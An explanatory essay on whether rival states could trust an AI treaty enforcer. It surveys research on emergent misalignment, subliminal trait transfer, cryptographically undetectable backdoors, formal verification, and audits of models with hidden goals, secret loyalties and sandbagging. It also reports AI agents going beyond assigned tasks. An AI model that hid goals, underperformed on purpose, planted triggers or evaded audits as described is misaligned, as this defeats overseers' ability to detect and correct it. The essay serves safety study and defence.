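A simple precaution is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout the training on insecure code. On average, a model had learned 93 percent of the task before it became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early could have prevented it and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it in much smaller steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the skill.

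Stopping early didn't work as well for medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared at 39 percent of training progress, and no model learned 90 percent of the task without becoming misaligned. If enforcement resembles the medical task more than the programming one, A and B might have to choose between a safe enforcer and a skilled one.

Kaczér and colleagues compared five other methods. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on deliberately bad answers in four subjects, then tested it on those subjects and on unrelated questions. In this experiment, the bad answers stand for whatever narrow job a developer wants to teach. A good method should therefore lower the first figure in each row and leave the second about where it was. These are the results for legal advice, each from one training run:

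| Method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Bad answers to legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's outputs | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Penalty for departing from its internal representations | 26.8% | 22.0% |
| Adding an "evil" signal during training, then removing it | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| Mixing in 5% ordinary examples | 2.3% | 21.2% |
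| Mixing in 5% selected examples | 0.8% | 21.7% |

The selected examples worked best. The researchers chose good answers that misaligned models predict much less well than the original model does. If training makes the model broadly misaligned, its error on these examples rises sharply, so training to reduce that error works against the change.

The output penalty can keep a model from learning new meanings for familiar symbols. Kaczér and colleagues tested it on arithmetic problems in which symbols had swapped meanings. The model got between 30 and 38 percent correct with ordinary training, but never more than 1 percent with the penalty. Treaties also give familiar words unusual meanings, for example by counting a training round without an engine as a missile, so the penalty might stop the enforcer from learning such definitions. However, it caused no trouble on a more realistic task in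 Faroese, a language the model hardly knew.

Mixing in ordinary data has limited misalignment elsewhere too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary conversation. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18 percent of the time.

But these methods may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. On the usual questions, even a model whose data was 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, the rate rose to 25 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code in the data, it was still 22.3 percent.

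The cue can be a topic instead of a format. Another model was trained on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Two other remedies also worked only partly. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour still misbehaved when a question resembled the code. After inoculation prompting, instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. So if A and B told the enforcer in training that cheating was allowed, a later order not to cheat might make it cheat. Training on the model's own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

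An enforcer with this fault could pass a general safety test and still fail at work, because its work would contain the cues from its training. A and B should test it on realistic treaty cases as well as on general questions. This would catch faults that appear in those cases, but a model can also have a hidden goal that depends on a cue nobody thinks to try.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

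Writing 10,000 realistic disputes by hand would be slow, so A and B might ask an existing AI system to produce them. That could pass on more than knowledge of the treaty. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

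1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the results.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats, even when the researchers have removed everything except numbers from the data. It can acquire harmful traits in the same way. Suppose A supplies the teacher and has secretly trained it to favour A. B could read every simulated dispute, find no bias, and still end up with an enforcer that favours A.

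The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. The theory is that if the two start with nearly the same weights, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other traits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the existing proof covers only one training step, though real training takes many.

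Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model without changing its large tables of weights. It adds to each one the product of two thin tables, and trains only the thin tables. Their width is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

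In their experiments, transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves 8.9 percent of the time before training and 50.4 percent afterwards, if the test used the same opening instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it named them only about 13 percent of the time. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only under low-rank training. However, Cloud's team got some of its most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains its models.

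*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. If a trait reached the first student, it weakened slowly along the chain but didn't disappear. A and B might create such a chain by accident if each year's enforcer wrote the training cases for its successor.

The parties could defend against this fairly easily by using a teacher and a student from unrelated model families. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that subliminal learning doesn't occur in that case. They could also train all the enforcer's weights, which takes more compute. Neither precaution would help if the teacher's bias was in the content of the disputes, for instance if A's excuses were always slightly more convincing than B's.

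### What carries over to an enforcer

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, so they probably exaggerate the risk for parties who train an enforcer on careful, lawful rulings. Kaczér and colleagues also trained their small model on good answers in the same four subjects. After training on secure code, the model gave misaligned answers to 1.3 percent of unrelated questions, up from about 0.1 percent before this training. After training on good legal, medical or security advice, the rate was at most 0.3 percent.

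But good training doesn't produce a single-purpose enforcer either. A general model trained to apply a missile treaty can still write poems, give medical advice and respond to flattery, and it keeps most of its earlier dispositions. A and B may welcome some of these, since a model still disposed to protect people might not disarm both sides just to prevent a breach. But they would be relying on values that neither chose and that aren't in the treaty.

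Answers to short questions are also weak evidence about a system that acts by itself for years. In 2026, developers reported that some of their AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures by leading models acting as autonomous agents. These reports don't establish what goals the systems had, but they are reasons to doubt that a general model will behave narrowly just because it is given a narrow task.

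A and B could avoid some of these problems by training a small model from scratch for a single job, such as counting missiles in satellite photographs. It would have no general habits for the training to disturb and no villainous persona to strengthen, which is a reason to expect less emergent misalignment. The experiments described above don't test this, because they all adjusted general models. The small model couldn't judge whether a fuel leak was a good excuse for delaying inspectors, so people or a more general system would have to handle such questions.

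A model trained only to count missiles could still misgeneralise, as the coin-collecting agent did after learning only one game. If every missile in the training photographs stood next to a launch truck, the model might learn to count trucks. A could then hide twenty missiles by parking their trucks somewhere else. B could catch this fault before signing by testing the model on photographs of missiles without trucks, but only if someone realised that the model might be relying on the trucks.

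## Can the absence of other goals be proved?

B can test an enforcer only on cases that someone thinks of, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible case at once. A and B first have to decide what they want it to establish. They might have any of three claims in mind:

- The goal claim is that the enforcer has no goal except keeping the deal.
- The behaviour claim is that the enforcer will never act outside its scope, whatever it observes.
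- The connection claim is that the enforcer can't act outside its scope, because nothing it is connected to would let it.

The connection claim is usually the easiest to prove, because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the enforcer. Suppose the enforcer runs on a sealed computer with one outgoing wire, and the machine at the other end recognises only three signals: "no breach", "destroy A's deposit" and "destroy B's deposit". Engineers could describe the wire and the machine completely, and the enforcer couldn't seize a factory, whatever its goals. It could still destroy the deposit of a party that had kept the deal. The claim also gives less protection as the enforcer gets more power. If the wire leads to a missile battery, the wiring won't stop the enforcer from firing at the wrong time.

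A proof of the behaviour claim would rule that out too, but it would have to cover what the program does with every possible input. The goal claim is the hardest to prove, because nobody has defined "goal" precisely enough to use in a proof about a large trained network. Proving it would also protect A and B less than they might expect. An enforcer with no other goal might still destroy both sides' missiles to raise the probability of compliance from 0.95 to 0.999. A hidden preference for A would be harmless if A and B could prove that the enforcer never acted on it. They care about its goals mainly because goals help to predict what it will do in cases they haven't examined, and a proof of the behaviour claim would cover every case.

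### What 3,000 successful tests establish

Without a proof, A and B can still estimate how often the enforcer fails. Suppose it rules correctly in 3,000 test disputes. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of such a perfect record would be

(1 − f)^3000.

The chance of passing all 3,000 tests is 5 percent when the failure rate f is about 0.001. So A and B can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about one in a thousand. After n tests with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n, so they would need about three million tests to lower it to one in a million. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a thousand. Even one in a thousand may be too high, because an enforcer that made one ruling a day at that rate would make about eleven wrong rulings in thirty years.

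The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the enforcer will meet. If A and B write thirty disputes and make a hundred slightly different copies of each, they don't have 3,000 independent tests.

The bound of one in a thousand also doesn't cover failures caused by a trigger that never appears in the tests. Suppose A has secretly trained the enforcer to approve any missile declaration that includes a certain 64-bit code. The chance that any of 3,000 random declarations contains the code is about one in six quadrillion. But A knows the code and can put it in every declaration it files, so the enforcer will approve them all, even the false ones. The bound would still be correct for ordinary declarations.

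### No checker works for every program

B cannot have a tool that correctly decides, for every program, whether it stays within its scope. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program does and not on how it is written. If some programs have a semantic property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for all programs, which of them have it.

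*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reason with a program built to defeat the checker. Suppose B has a checker that always gives the right answer. A writes an enforcer that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the enforcer's own code. If the checker approves the code, the enforcer seizes a factory. If the checker rejects it, the enforcer does nothing. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it can't always give the right answer.

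But A and B only need a proof about the one program they use, and they can refuse any program that lacks one. It's easy to prove, for example, that a program that always outputs "no breach" never seizes a factory. B's checker could also answer "don't know" in difficult cases. It would then reject some safe enforcers but never approve a dangerous one.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some safe systems can't be proved safe with a given set of mathematical rules. A and B would lose little by rejecting such systems if they could write another enforcer and prove it safe. The paper also points out that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to structural properties, such as whether a program's description has at most a hundred states. So A and B could agree on strict rules for writing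 the enforcer, chosen to make a proof about its behaviour easier, and use a tool to check that the enforcer follows them.

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, and combining the parts only in ways that preserve those properties. Feed-forward neural networks already have the useful property that they always finish, because they perform a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. In principle, someone could therefore check such a network's output for every input. But checking every 64-bit input at a billion a second would take about 585 years, and there are about 10^3010 possible images of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, too many for anyone ever to check.

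They therefore suggest a filter, a second program that checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. A and B then need a proof only about the filter. The filter could easily block any penalty above 3, but to block undeserved penalties it would also have to assess the evidence, which is the difficult part of the enforcer's job.

A filter that examines one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up. One inspection of a factory does little damage, but hourly inspections would force it to close. Melo and colleagues note that running a model in a loop can break guarantees that held for each output, and propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. A and B could use a similar counter to limit inspections to twenty a year.

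Engineers have already proved properties of software that people rely on. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter that carries a crew. But the effort of proof has risen steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann hopes AI will change that.

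People designed seL4 so that they could prove things about it, which isn't true of a trained network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a possible way around this. An automated method converted a network that had learned to add into ordinary computer code, and his group proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He calls it a toy example. A and B could use the same approach for the part of the enforcer that adds up missile counts. It would be much harder for the part that recognises missiles in photographs, because nobody has written a mathematical definition of what a missile looks like.

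### Backdoors that an inspector can't find

Rice's theorem concerns all programs, including very strange ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that a dishonest trainer can defeat inspection of ordinary ones too. Suppose, for example, that a bank pays a firm to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The program passes the bank's tests, but the firm knows how to make any application succeed by changing a few details, and could sell that service to customers. In the missile deal, A would be in the firm's position and B in the bank's.

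In one method, A trains a classifier honestly, then adds a routine that checks each input for a valid digital signature and overrides the classifier if it finds one. A secret key produces the signatures and a public key checks them. A could hide a signature in the last digits of the serial numbers in its missile declaration, and the enforcer would then approve the declaration however many missiles it listed. B can't find an input that triggers the override without forging a signature, but B might notice the extra routine in the code, because this method doesn't hide it.

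In the other method, A tampers only with the random numbers at the start of training. Take a network that gives each input a score

Σ w_i cos(θ_i)

and decides by whether the score is positive. Each angle θ_i depends on the input and on a set of random weights. A draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity in one secret direction. Moving the input slightly in that direction adds about half a turn to every angle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos(θ), a score of 0.8 becomes about −0.8 and the decision is reversed. B could read every weight, the training data and the random numbers and still be unable to tell this network from an honest one.

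| | Signature method | Random-number method |
|---|---|---|
| What B may do | Query the model as often as it likes | Read the whole model, its training data and its random numbers |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Cryptographic assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain lattice problems are hard (cosine networks), or finding a faint planted pattern in noisy data is hard (ReLU networks) |
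| If B sees the backdoor in use | B still can't make new triggers | B can copy the trigger to other inputs |

So neither method shows that an inspector with full access would miss a backdoor in a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-number method a proof of concept, because developers usually go on to train all of a network's weights. But they also show that B can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor. Any network can be rewritten as one of similar size that gives the same outputs and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. B should at least be suspicious of a network that training can't change.

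B might ask A to prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. A could do so and still plant a backdoor through the random numbers the program uses, so A and B would have to generate those numbers together. This helps only if A supplies just the computing power. If B also relies on A's expertise to design the training method, Goldwasser and colleagues think the problem is much harder.

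### Defending without finding the backdoor

B could try to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and averages the results. If A's trigger is a tiny change to a photograph, the noise stops it from working. But if A knows how much noise B will add, it can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change. B can't keep adding noise in response, because too much makes the classifier useless on ordinary photographs.

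*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) found that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor by using known facts about the right answers. Suppose B knows that the right answer for any list of numbers x is a fixed weighted sum, but doesn't know the weights. B picks a random list r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The result should equal the answer for x. If the sums wrap around like hours on a clock, x + r looks just as random as r, so neither question is likely to contain A's trigger. If the model is wrong on 0.1 percent of random lists, B's result is wrong at most 0.2 percent of the time. B doesn't have to look inside the model. But B can't use this method for a question like "is this object a missile?", because the right answers have no such simple structure.

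In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask which kinds of function can be defended against backdoors. They describe a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a trigger input but leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender can see the changed function and has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The trigger is chosen at random, which makes the defender's task easier than if the attacker could choose it.

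If neither side has any limit on computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier than learning, so B could sometimes recognise a trigger in a function it couldn't have learned. But defence becomes impossible when the functions are complex enough to be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that they do the same thing but their code no longer reveals how. A and B therefore have a reason to prefer a simple enforcer, even if a more general one would make better rulings.

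A could also plant a backdoor by mislabelling some of the training disputes. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method can't give A a lasting advantage like that of a secret key, because A can only plant a trigger rule that B could also learn. If 2,000 labelled examples were enough to teach the enforcer the rule, B can run the same training on 2,000 labelled examples of its own and get a model that recognises triggers about equally well.

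Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the reconstruction became more successful as the attack did. When the trigger used a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

The result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because it excludes backdoors that enter through the random numbers or through direct changes to the weights. It also assumes B has labelled examples of the trigger. B probably has none before A uses the backdoor, so Kaneko's method seems more useful for investigating a suspicious ruling than for deciding whether to sign.

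### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof that the enforcer never sends a certain signal is about the program alone. A and B also care about what happens to people and missiles, and a proof about those needs a description of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
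2. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or a similar guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

For the missile deal, the world model might describe how satellites detect missiles, how each side responds to a penalty, and what an attack on a silo would do. The specification might require that the chance of a ruling starting a war stay below one in a million per year. The verifier would then check whether the enforcer meets the specification, given the world model.

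A proof suits two parties, A and B, who distrust each other, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. Suppose A's AI system assigns a number to every situation the enforcer could get into, and the starting situation's number is below 100. If no permitted action can raise the number, and every forbidden situation has a number above 100, the enforcer never reaches a forbidden situation. B can check these facts without trusting the system that found the numbers. B still has to know that the proof is about the program the parties will actually install.

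Critics object that such a proof covers only the model, not the world. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs wouldn't make the lander's software fail. They had no proof that the lander would survive, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

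In the missile example, suppose the verifier proves that the yearly risk of war is below one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 2 percent chance that the model is badly wrong. The proof then guarantees only that the overall risk is at most about 2 percent. To lower that figure, A and B would need a better model, not a more elaborate proof, and the model would have to predict how frightened leaders behave.

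Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks some of the proposed proofs need biology far beyond present science. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

A reader of Dickson's essay replied that it argues against stronger claims than most advocates make. The advocates had proposed narrower proofs, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that an AI chip works only in one location. The reply seems right about devices with a few well-defined functions, and it supports trying to prove the connection claim. But it gives little reason to think anyone could prove that the enforcer won't start a war.

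AI systems might learn the world model from data, since people can't write down everything it needs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that include a measure of their error and have a form suitable for proofs. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe. A model could predict A's behaviour correctly on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and be wrong on the day A attacks.

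The largest public test of these ideas, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has become narrower. Its original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI models. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

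Ammann, who succeeded him, gives another reason for the May 2026 change of plan: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is now building open-source tools that help AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and mathematical models, and it will end in late 2027. It has dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical equipment, such as power grids, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. One aim of these projects is to contain AI agents, which could help A and B prove the connection claim. None of this work would prove that a powerful AI system has no goal except enforcing a treaty.

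### A specification of "only enforces this deal"

Even with perfect tools, A and B would have to write down what they want proved. Ammann expects that as proofs become cheaper, trust will come to rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully. For the missile deal, the specification would need at least:

- a definition of a breach in terms of what sensors record, because a verifier can't work with the word "missile" until someone defines it;
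- a complete list of the actions the enforcer may take, with everything else forbidden;
- the evidence each action requires, such as matching reports from two satellites, and the largest penalty for one breach;
- limits on totals, such as the number of inspections in a year;
- duties with deadlines, because a program that never does anything obeys every prohibition;
- the conditions under which it must stop, such as a message signed with both keys.

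If A and B list the permitted actions, they don't have to think of every forbidden one. But each permitted action must also be narrow. If the enforcer may write freely to military officers, it could persuade one of them to do something it isn't allowed to do itself. To prevent this, A and B could restrict its messages to a form with spaces for a date, a place and a number.

They would also have to choose acceptable levels of risk. Ammann describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. If B has few missiles to spare, it may insist that the chance of a wrongful penalty be at most one in a million, while A would accept one in a thousand to catch more breaches. A verifier can't resolve this disagreement, and how to combine such preferences fairly is one of the programme's open questions.

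The requirement that the program only enforce agreements is harder to express. One option is to require that the enforcer's decisions depend only on the evidence about a breach. If two situations contain the same evidence but differ in who leads A or what B has offered the enforcer, the ruling must be the same. If A and B swap places, the same penalty must apply to whichever of them committed the breach. These are claims about behaviour, so they can be stated without defining a goal.

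A and B could prove all of this for a very simple program. Suppose it receives just two numbers, the missile counts for A and B, each between 0 and 9,999. An ordinary computer could check the program's ruling for all 100 million possible pairs. If the program has no clock and remembers nothing between rulings, A has no other input in which to hide a trigger. But something has to turn satellite photographs into the two numbers, probably a trained network. If A has planted a backdoor in that network, the network can report 99 missiles when the photographs show 104, and the verified program will correctly rule that 99 is within the limit.

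## What do audits find when a model has a hidden goal?

Since nobody can yet prove much about a large trained network, A and B would have to audit theirs. They could question it, test it, examine its internals and read its training record. An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if such audits usually find the hidden goals that exist. Researchers measure this with *auditing games*, in which one team gives a model a hidden goal and people who don't know what it is try to find it.

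### One goal and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, describes how another team later planted the same goal in an open model. That team used artificial documents and examples of the behaviour, then trained the model not to disclose what it had learned.

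According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that examined the original model found its goal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders were more useful. These are second networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, such as "criticism of governments", with only a few active at a time.

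In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use sparse autoencoders and similar tools for looking inside a network. The agent found the goal in only 13 percent of runs, partly because it tended to stick to its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

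The tools for looking inside the model and the search of its training data were key to winning. An auditor who could only talk to the model would have had neither. So B should ask for the enforcer's weights, its training record, and a chance to question it. The success rates may not carry over to other audits, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent.

### Fifty-six models

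Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

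Three of the tools take the model out of its usual role, because a model that keeps a secret as an assistant may not keep it in another role:

- **Prefilling.** The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, and the model continues it.
- **User sampling.** The model writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Text completion.** The model continues a piece of plain text with no conversation around it.

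These tools made almost no difference when the agent had to use them by itself, but they were the best in the study when a second model wrote many varied inputs for them.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
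| Prefilling, with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |

The honesty adjustment did harm because models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. But the agent could fail to use good evidence. When a model cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

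How a model learned its behaviour mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs with the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The success rate averaged 22.2 percent for the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. With these models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

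Suppose B is 90 percent confident that A has supplied a sound enforcer. If an audit catches 58 percent of rigged enforcers, never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, B's confidence should rise to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.42),

or about 96 percent. With the 22 percent rate for the hardest models, it would rise only to 92 percent. When betrayal means destruction, B needs about 98 percent, so the audit would have to catch at least 82 percent of rigged enforcers. Real audits also raise false alarms, and an agent that has to make ten guesses will make ten about a sound enforcer too.

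### Looking for a secret inside the model

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and the third tailored its advice to the user's gender.

They looked for the secrets with sparse autoencoders and with a simpler tool called the *logit lens*. A language model computes its next word in many layers, and the logit lens shows which words would be most likely if the computation stopped partway. The secret can appear among those words even if the final answer leaves it out.

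A sparse autoencoder finds far more features than anyone can read, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature f by

score(f) = (average activity of f at selected positions in the prompt) × log(1/d_f),

where d_f is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. A feature with an average activity of 2 scores about 13.8 if it is active once in a thousand words, but only 1.4 if it is active in half of them. The ranking therefore favours features that are unusual as well as strong.

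Prefilling and user sampling still worked best. They let an auditor guess the coded instruction or the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time, although nearly every method failed on the secret word. The internal tools helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves nothing for the tools to find. They did better when the model answered ordinary questions that required the secret. B should therefore record the enforcer's internal activity while it rules on disputes, not while it answers questions about its loyalties.

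In an early draft of the study, the internal tools looked much better at finding the secret word because the training data contained little except material related to the secret, which left an unusually clear trace. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the data.

Other planted goals may also be unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a goal that arises naturally in training might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also states that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with natural ones. This is a serious problem if B is worried about accidents in training, but less so if B is worried that A will plant a goal, because A would be doing what the experimenters did, though probably with more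 care and money.

### Training a model to report on itself

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make questioning work better. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour, and then trained a small add-on, called an *introspection adapter*, that made every copy describe its own behaviour. They could then attach the adapter to a new copy and ask that copy what it had learned.

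An agent using the adapter succeeded in 59 percent of runs on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 percent for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

With the adapter, the copy of Marks's model also admitted 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never stated the goal behind them. Similarly, B might learn that the enforcer gives A longer deadlines and accepts A's excuses more easily, without learning that A had trained it to take A's side. Evidence of this favoritism would still be enough for B to reject the enforcer.

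Auditors would find it harder to detect a loyalty that was already in the original model when they trained the adapter, which puts B at a disadvantage if A supplies that model. In a test with two behaviours, the adapter revealed them in 22 and 26 percent of answers when the researchers had added them after the adapter was trained, but in only 8 and 10 percent when they were there from the start.

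Newer versions have improved the method. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) created extra training examples by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned copies, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) introduced a different adapter that detected all seven planted behaviours. The introspection adapter missed some of them and consistently reported wrong behaviours in their place. The new adapter needs the data the model was fine-tuned on, which gives B another reason to insist on seeing that data.

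### Secret loyalty

A rigged enforcer would probably have a *secret loyalty*, meaning it would quietly advance A's interests while appearing to work normally. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician. In the narrow circumstances they chose, the models encouraged users to take extreme action on the politician's behalf about 70 percent of the time. They did so for other politicians in at most 1 percent of conversations.

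Auditors who didn't know which politician the models served never detected the loyalty with any of five standard techniques, even if they knew the circumstances. When they knew the name, each technique worked in 0 to 17 percent of answers. Even a low rate could help B, because one genuine admission might be enough, and direct questioning produced two to five admissions in thirty answers from each of the main models. But when the researchers mixed the loyalty examples with much more ordinary data, thirty answers contained at most one admission.

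B has an advantage because it knows whom a rigged enforcer would most likely serve. Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor could in principle test every possible beneficiary in every plausible set of circumstances. With 200 beneficiaries, 500 sets of circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, that takes two million conversations. If A and B are the only possible beneficiaries, it takes 20,000.

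Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one in eight conversations in the data promoted the loyalty, seven of the sampled conversations received the highest rating, and five of those promoted it. When the share was about 3 percent, three received the highest rating, and one of those promoted it. These numbers are small, but a single example would give B a reason to investigate. The method could fail if the data looked innocent, as the number sequences did in the experiments on subliminal learning.

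### What human auditors missed

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether people could detect *sandbagging*, in which a model hides how capable it is. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals, they classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging.

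One of their tools was a *probe*, a simple classifier that looked for a pattern associated with deception in a model's internal activity. It correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but it also flagged harmless quirks in other models.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, with training allowed, and classified two of the five models correctly, still fewer than expected by chance. But training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. Training sometimes improved honest models too, which made it a poor detector.

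A and B could use this kind of training without accusing anyone. If A has trained the enforcer to do badly at recognising one type of missile, training it on a few correct examples of that type might restore its performance. They would need examples of every type, because training on one kind of task didn't reliably restore performance on others.

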